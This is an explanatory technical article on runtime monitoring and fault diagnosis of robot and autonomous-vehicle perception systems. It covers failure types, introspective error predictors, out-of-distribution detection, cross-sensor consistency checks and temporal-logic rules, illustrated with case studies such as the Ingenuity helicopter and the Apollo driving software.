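# Runtime monitoring and diagnosability of robot perception

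## What it means for a robot's perception to fail

A robot's perception system is the set of modules that turn sensor data into a description of the robot's surroundings and its own position. If that description places a kerb half a metre from its true position, the planning and control programs can work correctly and still steer the robot into it. Runtime monitoring means checking, while the robot operates, whether the description is reliable. The system is diagnosable if the results of these checks are enough to work out which part has failed.

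Perception begins with sensors. Cameras record images, lidar measures distances by timing pulses of laser light, radar does much the same with radio waves, and an inertial measurement unit records accelerations and rotations. Detection modules search this data for objects and return a list of obstacles, each usually with a position, a class such as "car" or "cyclist", and a confidence score. Tracking links detections over time, so a pedestrian who appears in thirty successive images counts as one person with a velocity.

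Localization estimates where the robot is. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* describes how this worked on Ingenuity, the small helicopter that NASA flew on Mars from 2021 to 2024. Ingenuity added up its inertial measurements to estimate its position, speed and tilt, but small errors grow quickly when measurements are summed this way. A downward-looking camera therefore took 30 pictures a second. For each picture, the algorithm read the timestamp, predicted where rocks and ripples already in view should now appear, and used the difference between their predicted and actual positions to correct the estimate.

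Finally, fusion merges the outputs of several modules into one. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) explain their theory in *Monitoring of Perception Systems* with a very small system of this kind, which is used as the running example throughout. A camera detector and a lidar detector each produce a list of obstacles. A fusion module combines the two lists into a third, which the planning software acts on. In the example, the system runs in a car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

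### Ways to be wrong

Perception sometimes fails because a part malfunctions. On Ingenuity's sixth flight, in May 2021, a glitch about 54 seconds after take-off lost a single camera image and left every later image with an inaccurate timestamp. The timestamps mattered much more than the lost image, because they made the navigation algorithm keep correcting the helicopter's motion for errors that did not exist. The helicopter rocked back and forth, rolling and pitching by more than 20 degrees, but still landed within about 5 metres of its target. NASA attributes the landing to a wide stability margin and to a design decision, made for other reasons, not to use camera images in the last phase of descent.

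In other cases, a perception system gives a wrong answer even though nothing has broken. In 2020 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit an overturned truck in Taiwan after failing to detect it. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, recreated the scene in a driving simulator with Apollo Auto, Baidu's open-source driving software, and it also hit the truck. A neural network, which learns its task from examples, can run its code correctly and still report no obstacle where there is a truck. There is no term for this in older kinds of software debugging, because the code has no bug. Researchers who work on perception monitoring still count it as a failure, and they use "failure" and "fault" interchangeably for it.

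Perception can also fail when a robot leaves its operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as places, weather and speeds, for which its designers built it. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory designed the navigation system of the Mars helicopter Ingenuity for flat, pebbly ground. On its 72nd flight, in January 2024, Ingenuity flew over steep, nearly featureless sand ripples, and about 20 seconds after take-off the software could no longer find enough surface features to track. The helicopter landed with too much sideways speed and broke its rotor blades. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives this account of the crash as the most likely of several that fit the data.

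*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leaving the design domain from meeting an out-of-distribution input, which is an input unlike the data on which engineers trained a module. In the running example, a foggy crossing is outside the domain if the designers excluded fog. A pedestrian in a carnival costume on a clear day is inside the domain but may look unlike anything in the training images. The camera detector can also miss an ordinary pedestrian in ordinary light for no reason anyone can identify.

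Training data can match a system's design domain poorly, as Dario and colleagues saw in their own test case, a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Only about 64% of the 12,212 training images in a public dataset fell inside the range of approach positions and angles in their design domain. They discarded the rest before training. The network still made an error in about one in five of the 2,212 test images, and most of those errors came on images from inside the approach range.

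These categories overlap in practice. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) groups noise from a defective sensor with snow and nightfall, because each changes the image without changing what is in it. A failing camera is therefore both a breakdown and a source of unfamiliar input. The survey treats a dog crossing the road as a different problem when the network's training set had no class for dogs. Cleaning up the image cannot help in that case, because every class the network can output is wrong.

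Some bad outcomes come from bad decisions rather than perception failures. In April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Because the car had described the road well enough, the fault lay in its decision to drive on, and a perception monitor should not have raised an alarm.

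### Detecting a failure and identifying it

A failure mode is a specific way a module or an output can be wrong. In the running example, the camera detector can receive an out-of-distribution image, its obstacle list can lack an obstacle, and the fusion module can pair the wrong obstacles. At any instant, each failure mode is either active (1) or inactive (0). With three modules, three outputs and one failure mode for each, a row of six digits describes the state of the whole system.

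Fault detection means deciding whether the row contains any 1, and fault identification means deciding which entries are 1. Six digits allow 64 different rows, so detection has to separate the row of zeros from the other 63, while identification has to pick out a single row. Solving identification therefore also solves detection, but not the reverse. Suppose the lidar list contains a pedestrian and the camera list does not. A monitor can immediately raise an alarm that something is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the camera detector missed a person or the lidar detector reported one who wasn't there.

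Antonante and colleagues separate modules from outputs because a program can inspect outputs directly, for example by comparing two lists of obstacles, whereas engineers can rarely measure whether a module is failing internally and mostly have to infer it from the outputs. Antonante and colleagues also assume that the designer knows the possible failure modes beforehand, from the hazard analysis that safety engineers already carry out. To cover modes that the analysis misses, they allow an entry called "unknown failure mode". This makes the list formally complete, but an alarm under that entry is less useful to an engineer because it doesn't identify a module to examine.

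A robot needs to identify a fault as well as detect it, because faults differ in severity. An error in the position of a car on the far side of a divided highway matters much less than a missed pedestrian straight ahead, and a robot that brakes hard for both will create new dangers. The identity of the fault also determines which information the robot can still use. On its sixth flight, Ingenuity stopped oscillating once it stopped using the camera images, which it did on a fixed schedule and not because a monitor had found the bad timestamps. A monitor that had traced the trouble to the camera stream could perhaps have dropped it sooner, although estimates based on inertial measurements alone drift over time.

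Offline, a record of which modules fail and how often helps developers decide which part of the system to work on first. It also helps investigators reconstruct accidents, such as the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. Identifying which output to distrust is urgent at runtime, but designers and regulators usually care more about which module produced the faulty output.

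### Why testing beforehand is not enough

Developers find many of these failures before release, but testing cannot cover all the conditions that a robot will meet. Developers usually split one large dataset into a part for training and a part for testing. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) point out in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* that both parts then come from the same distribution, so a high test score is evidence of how the system will perform on more data of that kind. The test also omits any weather, places and objects that the dataset lacks.

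Testing on the road avoids that problem, but a company would need billions of miles to show statistically that automated cars crash less often than human drivers, according to an estimate that Antonante and colleagues cite. Those miles would have to cover every representative driving condition, and in principle the company would have to start again after each software update. Simulation makes it easier to accumulate miles, but building a simulator that reproduces the real world closely enough is still an unsolved problem. Scenario-based testing covers only the scenarios that someone has thought of. Counting how often a safety driver has to intervene shows whether a system is improving, but not whether it is safe.

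Some problems surface after driving systems have entered service. In June 2026 Waymo reported a recall of up to 3,871 of its driving systems because the software might let a vehicle enter a closed freeway construction zone (NHTSA, 2026). The fault may have been in perception or in planning.

A monitor may also miss the failures that testing misses, because engineers tune it on data too and measure its error rates on tests with the same limits. The case for monitoring is that a monitor checks the situation the robot is actually in, even if no test included that situation.

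### Evidence without ground truth

Ground truth is the real state of the world, which determines whether an output is right or wrong. A simulator provides it automatically, and people can draw the correct boxes on recorded images by hand, but it is not available in deployment. If the car at the crossing had a reliable list of the pedestrians present, it would not need the detectors. A monitor therefore has to infer errors from indirect evidence.

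Some of that evidence comes from the module itself, such as the confidence score that the camera detector gives each obstacle. This score is very easy to collect, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that neural networks can return wrong answers with high confidence, and an obstacle that the detector missed has no score. Other modules provide more independent evidence. For example, the lidar's list of obstacles can contradict the camera's list. Agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both detectors can miss the same pedestrian.

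Earlier perception outputs can help reveal failures because the world changes continuously. A pedestrian who was on the crossing a third of a second ago should still be near it. Physics also limits how much readings can change. In their 2021 paper, Antonante and colleagues give the example of satellite positioning, where two consecutive position readings cannot be arbitrarily far apart because a vehicle has a finite speed. A reading that breaks such a limit is almost certainly wrong, but many failures don't break any physical limit, such as when a car fails to detect a pedestrian.

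When a monitor relies on disagreement between sensors, its evidence of a failure can disappear while the failure continues. In a simulated drive in the 2022 paper, Antonante and colleagues had a deer cross the road in front of a car running Apollo, with a radar added to the camera and lidar. The radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so the monitor correctly inferred that the camera had missed an obstacle. A few metres further on, the deer left the radar's field of view. The camera and lidar both missed it, so the sensors' outputs no longer disagreed, and the alarm stopped while the deer was still there. The alarm resumed when the radar detected the deer again. A robot that took the absence of an alarm to mean the road was clear would have sped up at the wrong moment. Antonante and colleagues suggest using past detections as well, because an obstacle that has merely left a sensor's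 view has probably not vanished.

### How to judge a monitor

A monitor can raise a false alarm when nothing is wrong or miss a failure when one occurs. Papers often measure these errors using precision, the share of alarms that were correct, and recall, the share of failures that the monitor caught. Either error is easy to eliminate if the other is allowed to increase. For example, a monitor that sounds constantly misses no failures, but its false alarms keep the robot from ever moving.

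The runway experiment shows how hard it is to keep both missed errors and false alarms low. Dario and colleagues combined three monitors, which checked the aircraft's position and angle, the general appearance of the image, and unusual activity inside the network. The network was wrong on about 20 of every 100 test images. The monitors caught roughly half of those errors, but they also rejected about 31 images that the network had got right, so fewer than one alarm in four was for a real error. The test was strict, because it counted a runway box as wrong unless it closely overlapped the true box, and the researchers chose simple monitors to illustrate the approach. Even so, they conclude that a system that rejects this much good data is not ready for safety-critical use.

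Those figures treat each image separately and leave out time. Warning time is the interval between an alarm and the harm it should help prevent. It has to cover the monitor's computation, the choice of a response and the response itself. In the deer scenario, the first alarm came 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and could brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needed about 1.4 seconds to stop. Antonante and colleagues repeated the run ten times in different light and weather, with no false alarms and an average warning time of 7.54 seconds.

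That is a comfortable margin, but the car was travelling at only about 30 kilometres per hour. If it held its speed, the first alarm came some 60 metres before the point of impact. At 108 kilometres per hour, a normal motorway speed, a car with the same brakes needs 75 metres to stop, so an alarm at 60 metres would come too late to prevent the crash by braking alone.

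## Judging a module by its own signals

A monitor that uses only the module it checks can raise an alarm as soon as the module produces an output, without waiting for a second sensor or a later image. It can use four kinds of signal. Output confidence is the score the module gives its own answer. Estimated uncertainty measures how much the answer would vary if engineers had trained the module slightly differently. Distance from the training data measures how unusual an input is. Finally, engineers can train a second model to predict the module's errors, an approach roboticists call introspection.

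### How to compute each signal

A neural network that sorts images into K classes first produces a raw score s(k) for each class k. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(s(k)) / (exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(K)))

The maximum softmax probability is the largest probability the network assigns to any class, and the monitor raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold. Scores of 5 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "car" give a maximum of 0.94, while scores of 2, 1.5 and 1 give 0.51. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this test as a baseline for detecting both wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They warned that the probability is misleading as a measure of confidence when taken by itself. One reason, according to *Igeood*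 (2022), is that networks tend to put nearly all the probability on a single class. The probabilities also have to add up to 1 over the classes the network was trained on, so a network shown a dog must divide all the probability among pedestrian, cyclist and car.

To estimate uncertainty, engineers can train an ensemble, which is a set of networks for the same task that start from different random values or learn from different samples of the data. Each of the n networks processes the same image and gives a probability, and the monitor computes how far these probabilities spread around their mean m:

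V = ((p₁ − m)² + … + (pₙ − m)²) / n

Suppose five networks give "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.6 and their variance V is 0.052. If all five had answered 0.6, the mean would be the same but V would be zero. Agreement does not prove that the answer is right, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

Dropout provides a similar measure from a single network. *IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) passed each piece of an image through one network 20 times, switching off a random half of the units in two layers each time, and used the variance of the 20 outputs to measure uncertainty. Setting aside the most uncertain 30% of the data raised the network's accuracy on the rest by about 6 points, to more than 96%.

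Distance scores use a network's features, the numbers that one of its inner layers computes from an image. For the training images of one class, engineers calculate the mean μ of the features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely each feature varies and which features vary together. If a new image has features z, its squared Mahalanobis distance from the class is:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

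The monitor repeats this for every class and keeps the smallest result. With one feature, D is the number of standard deviations between the image's value and the mean. A value 5 units from the mean is therefore very unusual if the standard deviation is 1, but ordinary if it is 10.

To train an error predictor, engineers run the finished module on labelled data and record e(x) = 1 for every input x it gets wrong and e(x) = 0 for every input it gets right. They then train a second model g, the predictor, so that g(x) is as close as possible to e(x) on average. Once trained, g runs without labels, and for inputs similar to the training examples, g(x) estimates the probability that the module is wrong.

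### Introspection in robots, 2014 to 2023

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, built an error predictor called ALERT that uses only the input image. It describes each image with 14 generic features, such as colour, texture and line patterns, and gives them to a support vector machine, a standard method for learning to classify or score things from examples. Because ALERT doesn't use the vision system's output, it can reject an image before the system processes it. They tested ALERT on several kinds of vision system, including some that label every pixel as "grass", "gravel" and so on for a ground robot. A system's own confidence score often predicted failure better than ALERT did, but adding the two scores worked better than either alone.

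Zhang and colleagues also gave each program 1 point for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. They report that ALERT raised the total by up to seven times. That gain doesn't fit their description of the test, in which 65% of the images count as correct. A program that always answers would then earn 0.65 − 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.475 points per image, and a perfect monitor could raise this only to 0.65. A sevenfold gain would be possible if 65% of the images counted as wrong, so the paper may have swapped the shares of correct and wrong images.

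Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can sometimes predict a system's errors even when the same training couldn't have removed them, because many vision programs don't learn from data at all, and knowing that an answer is wrong often reveals little about the right one. A program that labels every pixel, for example, has an enormous number of possible outputs, and an alarm rules out only one of them. Training also usually rewards a classifier for correct labels, not for a confidence score that matches its chance of being right.

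Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, applied the idea to a small drone that flew through dense forest and mapped the trees with a single forward camera. Their predictor combined one network for still images with another for optical flow, the apparent motion of pixels between images. To create training labels, they checked the single-camera system against a stereo camera pair, which measures depth more reliably. Each label was the share of possible flight paths that the single-camera system had correctly classed as clear or blocked. They collected 60,000 images in summer and winter and trained on 50,000 of them.

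When the failure score was above 0.5 in flight, the drone stopped following its plan and moved in a straight line without rotating for three seconds, because fast rotation and bad exposure were known to ruin its depth estimates. At 1.5 metres per second, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average without a crash, and it did significantly better than it did without introspection. The experiment tested the monitor and the emergency manoeuvre together, so the improvement doesn't show how accurate the alarms were.

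The IVOA system of Rabiee and Biswas divides each image into overlapping patches of 100 by 100 pixels, because a single score for the whole image wouldn't show where the problem is. For each patch, it predicts whether a stereo obstacle detector will find a real obstacle, correctly report free ground, miss an obstacle or report one that isn't there. A Kinect depth sensor on one robot supplied the training labels automatically, and other robots could use the trained model without a Kinect. The data covered more than 1.4 kilometres of driving and about 6 million patches. Rabiee and Biswas grouped the predicted failures and found that the main causes were reflections and the dark edges at the bottom of walls. The Kinect works poorly in sunlight, so the training data left out bright outdoor scenes.

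*IV-SLAM* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2020) uses error prediction to prevent failures as well as detect them. SLAM, or simultaneous localization and mapping, tracks points in successive images to estimate the camera's position and build a map. It fails when too many of them are on reflections, shadows or moving objects. IV-SLAM gives every part of an image a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores where points are less reliable. It learns these scores from the gap between where a mapped point should appear in an image and where the program finds it. A separate lidar system is needed only in training, to exclude images in which the camera's estimated position was already badly wrong.

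IV-SLAM takes fewer points from high-cost areas and limits how far the points it does use can distort the result. The limit for a point with cost c is proportional to (1 − c) / (1 + c), so a point with c = 0.5 has a third of the limit of a fully reliable one. On difficult data from real robots, IV-SLAM's average distance between tracking failures was more than 70% longer than that of the same kind of SLAM without error prediction.

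*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) explains that crashes are too rare to provide enough training data for predicting them directly. The method therefore learns to recognize likely perception errors in images and then learns how often those errors lead to failed navigation. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) extends the approach to a depth estimator that is itself a neural network.

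### Current results on missed objects

Recent studies of detectors focus on missed objects, which have no confidence score. These studies often report AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested a monitor for CenterPoint, a network that detects objects in lidar scans. A scan counted as a failure if CenterPoint missed a road user, or placed one more than 3 metres from its true position, in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. TRIM reduces the detector's internal features to simple statistics, such as means and maxima, and a small network uses the statistics from four successive scans to detect failures. The test set contained 6,019 scans from public driving data, about 15%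 of them failures.

| Monitor | AUROC | Good scans flagged when the monitor catches 95% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence score in the scan | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Distance from the 50 nearest error-free training scans | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| Learned error predictor, one scan | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| Learned error predictor, four scans (TRIM) | 0.704 | 75.9% |

The detector's confidence was worse than random guessing at indicating its errors. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because crowded scenes contain more objects to miss, but also more objects that the detector recognizes with high confidence.

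Even TRIM, which had the best result, would raise far too many false alarms to be used alone. Out of 1,000 scans like those in the test, about 153 contain a failure. TRIM would catch 145 of them but also flag about 643 good scans, so only 18% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 15% for random alarms. At a setting that misses half the failures, it flags 24% of good scans. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend it as a lightweight addition to other evidence, since its last stage takes less than 0.2 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

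*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that compares the features of the camera detector YOLOv8 with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network trained on unlabelled pictures. The monitor converts each set of features into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. Training makes the angle small when YOLOv8 has found everyone in the image and large when it has missed someone. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.929 for detecting missed people in everyday photographs. The gap between this and TRIM's 0.704 doesn't show which method is better, because the sensors, data and definitions of failure all differ.

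Without the monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in the test photographs. With the monitor set to reject about 5% of good images, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images that remained. The monitor removes images in which the detector is likely to have missed someone, but it doesn't find those people, so a robot would still need a way to respond when an image is rejected.

The improvement was much smaller on unfamiliar kinds of image. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six categories that also included cartoons, sketches and tattoos, it rose from an average of 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives about 85% for both familiar and new kinds of image, but its own results contradict this.

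### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested three methods that look for unusual features in YOLOv8. On the everyday photographs, their AUROC was between 0.525 and 0.543, barely better than guessing. The comparison gives the new monitor an advantage, because it learned from labelled failures while the other three learned only from images without failures. Their low scores still suggest that, by these methods' measures, the photographs in which YOLOv8 misses people aren't unusual.

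Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that monitors should look for wrong outputs, and that unfamiliar inputs are an unreliable substitute. Even a monitor that perfectly recognizes unfamiliar images can fail with the camera detector at the pedestrian crossing. It correctly stays silent when the detector finds an ordinary pedestrian, and correctly raises an alarm when the detector misses a pedestrian in a carnival costume. But the detector may well find the person in the costume, in which case the alarm is false and the car brakes unnecessarily. In the most dangerous case, the detector misses an ordinary pedestrian in good light and the monitor gives no warning because the image is familiar.

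It is also hard to say exactly when an image becomes "unfamiliar". Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. No step is clearly the point where the images stop resembling the training data. Wrong answers are much easier to identify than unfamiliar images if the test data is labelled. Which answers are wrong also depends on the network, since two networks with the same training data can fail on different images.

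To measure the gap, the researchers used each image's source dataset to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. They tested it on two network designs and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. The easiest sets contained only classes that the network had never learned, so every answer on them was wrong. Even there, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median experiment, because the remaining errors were on familiar images. It caught a smaller share when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or altered to cause errors.

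These percentages depend on how many unfamiliar images a test contains. Suppose a network is right on 93.7% of familiar images and always wrong on unfamiliar ones. If half of all images are unfamiliar, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches about 94% of the errors. If only one image in 100 is unfamiliar, it catches about 14%, because most errors now occur on familiar images. A robot that spends most of its time in ordinary conditions is closer to the second case.

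Later papers take the same view. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), which Guérin and Delmas co-wrote, judges monitors by the wrong answers they reject, and Dario and colleagues describe the detection of unfamiliar inputs as "at best, a rough proxy" for errors. The same distance score can be used to detect either unfamiliar inputs or errors, but the choice affects how engineers should prepare the monitor. In tests by Guérin and colleagues, one network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out of a simple monitor's examples of normal data raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77% and reduced its precision very slightly.

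Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still useful. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends it as one of several monitors because it can reveal changes in a robot's surroundings. These changes may be sudden, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, or slow, such as plants growing around a farm robot. When the change is slow, a steady rise in distance scores could warn engineers before errors become common.

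Error predictors learn from mistakes on familiar data, which is also a weakness when conditions change. On sketches, a distance score that looks for unusual features did better than the monitor of Zimmermann and colleagues. YOLOv8 found 34.1% of the people in the images the distance score accepted, and 29.5% of those in the images the monitor accepted. Distance scores may therefore be more useful than error predictors when conditions change drastically, and less useful otherwise.

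Another proposal is to check whether a network has used the right evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a monitor that checks inside the network for the features its output normally relies on. If they are absent, the monitor discards the output, even when the image looks valid and the network's confidence is high. The paper calls such inputs "out-of-model-scope". Guérin and colleagues use the same term for any input on which the network is wrong, so results for "out-of-model-scope" inputs are not always comparable.

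### Whether a monitor can learn to recognize the unfamiliar

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs usually learn from familiar examples only, which raises the question of whether such detection is possible in general. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) studied this question in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* using the theory of probably approximately correct learning, where a problem is learnable if some method, given enough examples, will very probably come close to the best achievable error rate. They found a condition that the detection problem must meet to be learnable and proved that in several settings no method can succeed.

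A training set might contain no pedestrians in costume because they are a rare part of ordinary traffic that the sample missed, or because they belong to a situation the designers never covered. The training set is the same in both cases, so the monitor must classify a costumed pedestrian the same way in both, and it will be wrong in one. Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions causes a different problem. If both can produce the same image, even unlimited data can't reliably separate them.

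Fang and colleagues point out that some conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic. The usual definition of learnability is uniform: one fixed number of examples must be enough for every case under consideration. They also study a non-uniform definition, which allows harder cases to need more examples, and show that several negative results become positive under it. For the learnable cases, they provide specific methods and calculate how much data each needs.

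This is encouraging for theory but of limited help to a robot's designers. Under the non-uniform definition, a rare condition could require a very large amount of data, and designers may not know in advance how rare it is. Both papers also concern recognizing unfamiliar inputs, so even a perfect solution would not address errors on familiar ones.

### Monitors that share data and features with the module

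A monitor that relies on a detector's features can fail for the same reason as the detector. If the detector's layers turn a pedestrian in dark clothing into almost the same features as an empty road, the detector reports nothing. A distance score computed from those features will be low because empty roads are common in the training data, so the monitor will miss the error too.

Sharing training data is also a problem, because a network usually makes fewer errors on images it has learned from than on new ones. An error predictor trained on those images therefore has fewer errors to learn from, and they may not be typical. Zimmermann and colleagues trained their monitor on the same photographs that YOLOv8 had learned from. The monitor worked well on separate test photographs of the same kind, so YOLOv8 apparently still made enough errors on its training photographs for the monitor to learn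 from.

Several experiments suggest that a monitor benefits from information the module doesn't use. ALERT was least effective on a program that predicts how memorable a photograph is, and that program used many of the same image features as ALERT. Daftry and colleagues compared their separate predictor with the uncertainty estimates from three depth-estimation methods. For an inaccurate method, the uncertainty estimate was hardly better than chance because it depended on the same unreliable calculations. The separate predictor still worked well for that method.

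The choice of layer matters even within one detector. TRIM worked best with features from the early and middle layers of CenterPoint. Adding features from a later stage lowered its AUROC from 0.704 to 0.692, and using the later stage alone gave 0.637. This may be because early layers still contain traces of objects that later processing removes.

An outside network can help predict a module's mistakes, but it evidently has to be combined with information about the module. When Zimmermann and colleagues trained a monitor on DINO's features alone, YOLOv8 found 69.1% of the people in the accepted images, compared with 84.5% when the monitor used both networks. The researchers don't report a monitor trained with the same labels on YOLOv8's features alone, so it is less clear how much DINO adds. Running a second large network also takes time, and they did not measure the delay.

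IVOA takes its training labels from a Kinect, a separate sensor, so the labels include mistakes that the cameras alone would not reveal. After training, however, the monitor has only a camera image. If it has learned that glare or a plain white wall often leads to errors, it can warn of likely errors without identifying what the detector missed. If a pedestrian leaves no trace in the image, the monitor can at best flag bad conditions, whereas a lidar might still detect the person.

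## Consistency checks between sensors and over time

A consistency check compares two pieces of information that should agree, such as the obstacle lists from a camera and a lidar, or the positions of one pedestrian in two successive images. It needs no labelled examples of failures and no access to a module's internals. It can also catch errors that are not detectable from a module's own signals. For example, if the camera detector misses a pedestrian completely, the lidar's list may still include her.

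In their 2021 paper, Antonante and colleagues sort these checks into four classes:

- An admissibility check compares a reading with a known range, such as the accelerations that a car can physically produce. A wrong reading inside the range passes.
- A check between modules compares two outputs that describe the same thing, such as two lists of obstacles.
- A fusion check compares a fused estimate with the inputs that went into it. For example, a fused position may show that one of several motion estimates was far off.
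- A temporal check compares outputs from different moments, from one module or from several.

The researchers combined several of these checks in a simulated test of a car's localization. One check raised an alarm if the fused position and the satellite position were more than 1 metre apart. Another tested whether the change in the fused position fitted the measured accelerations and rotations. The researchers corrupted the satellite readings for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at a time, and the monitor detected the fault in every test. The satellite comparison would be weak on its own, because a fusion module that gives a bad reading too much weight moves its estimate towards that reading, so the two agree. The inertial measurements don't come from the satellites, so they can reveal the jump in position.

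### Three tests for lists of obstacles

For obstacles, Antonante and colleagues give exact tests in their 2022 paper. Let A and B be the lists that two modules produce at the same moment. The monitor first discards every obstacle outside a region Ω, which contains only places that both sensors can see and that lie within 5 metres of a drivable lane. It then pairs obstacles from the two lists so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, and runs three tests:

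- Missed or false obstacle: FAIL if A and B contain different numbers of obstacles in Ω.
- Wrong position: FAIL if the two positions in any pair are 2.5 metres or more apart.
- Wrong class: FAIL if the two obstacles in any pair have different classes.

The counting test is very crude. If the camera reports a parked car and a pedestrian, while the lidar reports the parked car and a non-existent object 12 metres beyond the pedestrian, the test passes because both lists have two entries. The monitor then pairs the pedestrian with the non-existent object, and the position test fails. The monitor has detected a fault but reports it as a position error, when the lidar actually missed one obstacle and falsely detected another. The 2021 version of the test avoids this by looking for any obstacle in one list that has no match in the other.

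The position test misses some potentially serious errors, such as a 2.4-metre error that puts a pedestrian on the pavement when she is in the road. A smaller threshold would catch this but would also raise more alarms over ordinary differences between sensors. The class test covers only paired obstacles, so it cannot check a pedestrian whom only one sensor has found. None of the three tests can show which list is wrong, so a monitor has to combine many results to work that out.

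Designers can also choose not to count some disagreements as faults, such as when a lidar detects an object to the left of the car that a forward-facing camera cannot see. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a test might also ignore an obstacle that the camera reports with low confidence and the lidar doesn't report. This removes some false alarms, but it is risky because the low-confidence detection may be a real person.

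They tried an earlier set of tests on the overturned truck from the Taiwan crash, in four simulated conditions. Apollo failed to detect the truck in 70% of cases and crashed 14 times. The monitor rated an alarm high-severity if the disagreement was in the car's own lane, and low-severity if it was elsewhere on the road. Between 91.5% and 100% of high-severity results were correct, depending on the conditions. The lowest figure was for rain, when Apollo sometimes reported patches of wet road as obstacles. On average, the alarm came about 4 seconds before impact.

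The paper describes these figures as percentages of test runs, but they are probably percentages of the high-severity alarms, because the correct and false figures add up to exactly 100 in every condition and a value such as 0.58% couldn't come from ten runs. If so, they measure how reliable the high-severity alarms were, but not how many failures the monitor missed. Low-severity alarms that weren't followed by a collision were common (43% in clear weather and 68% in traffic), mostly because the camera had missed obstacles on the pavement or in other lanes.

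### Writing rules about time

A phrase like "a cyclist should stay a cyclist" is too vague for a program to check. For how long, and how sure must the detector be? Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about sequences of events, and Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) is a version for the output of object detectors. Fainekos, Amor and colleagues (2020), in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles*, a patent application, illustrate it with a rule for a car following a cyclist. If an object is a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, it must still be a cyclist with a probability above 0.6 in each of the next five frames, or images. In TQTL:

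G( x. ∀id@x, (C(x, id) = cyclist ∧ P(x, id) > 0.7) → G( y. (x ≤ y ∧ y ≤ x + 5) → (C(y, id) = cyclist ∧ P(y, id) > 0.6) ) )

G means "in this frame and every later one". The prefix "x." stores the current frame number under the name x, so the rest of the formula can refer to it. The expression ∀id@x means "for every object in frame x". C and P stand for an object's class and its probability. The arrow means "if … then".

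Here are two invented sequences, in which the detector classes the object as a cyclist throughout, with these probabilities:

| Frame | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence A | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Sequence B | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Sequence A passes. Frame 0 is above 0.7, so the rule applies to frames 1 to 5, and all of them are above 0.6. No later frame is above 0.7, so the drop to 0.45 in frame 6 does not violate the rule. Sequence B fails because frame 1 is also above 0.7, which extends the requirement to frame 6.

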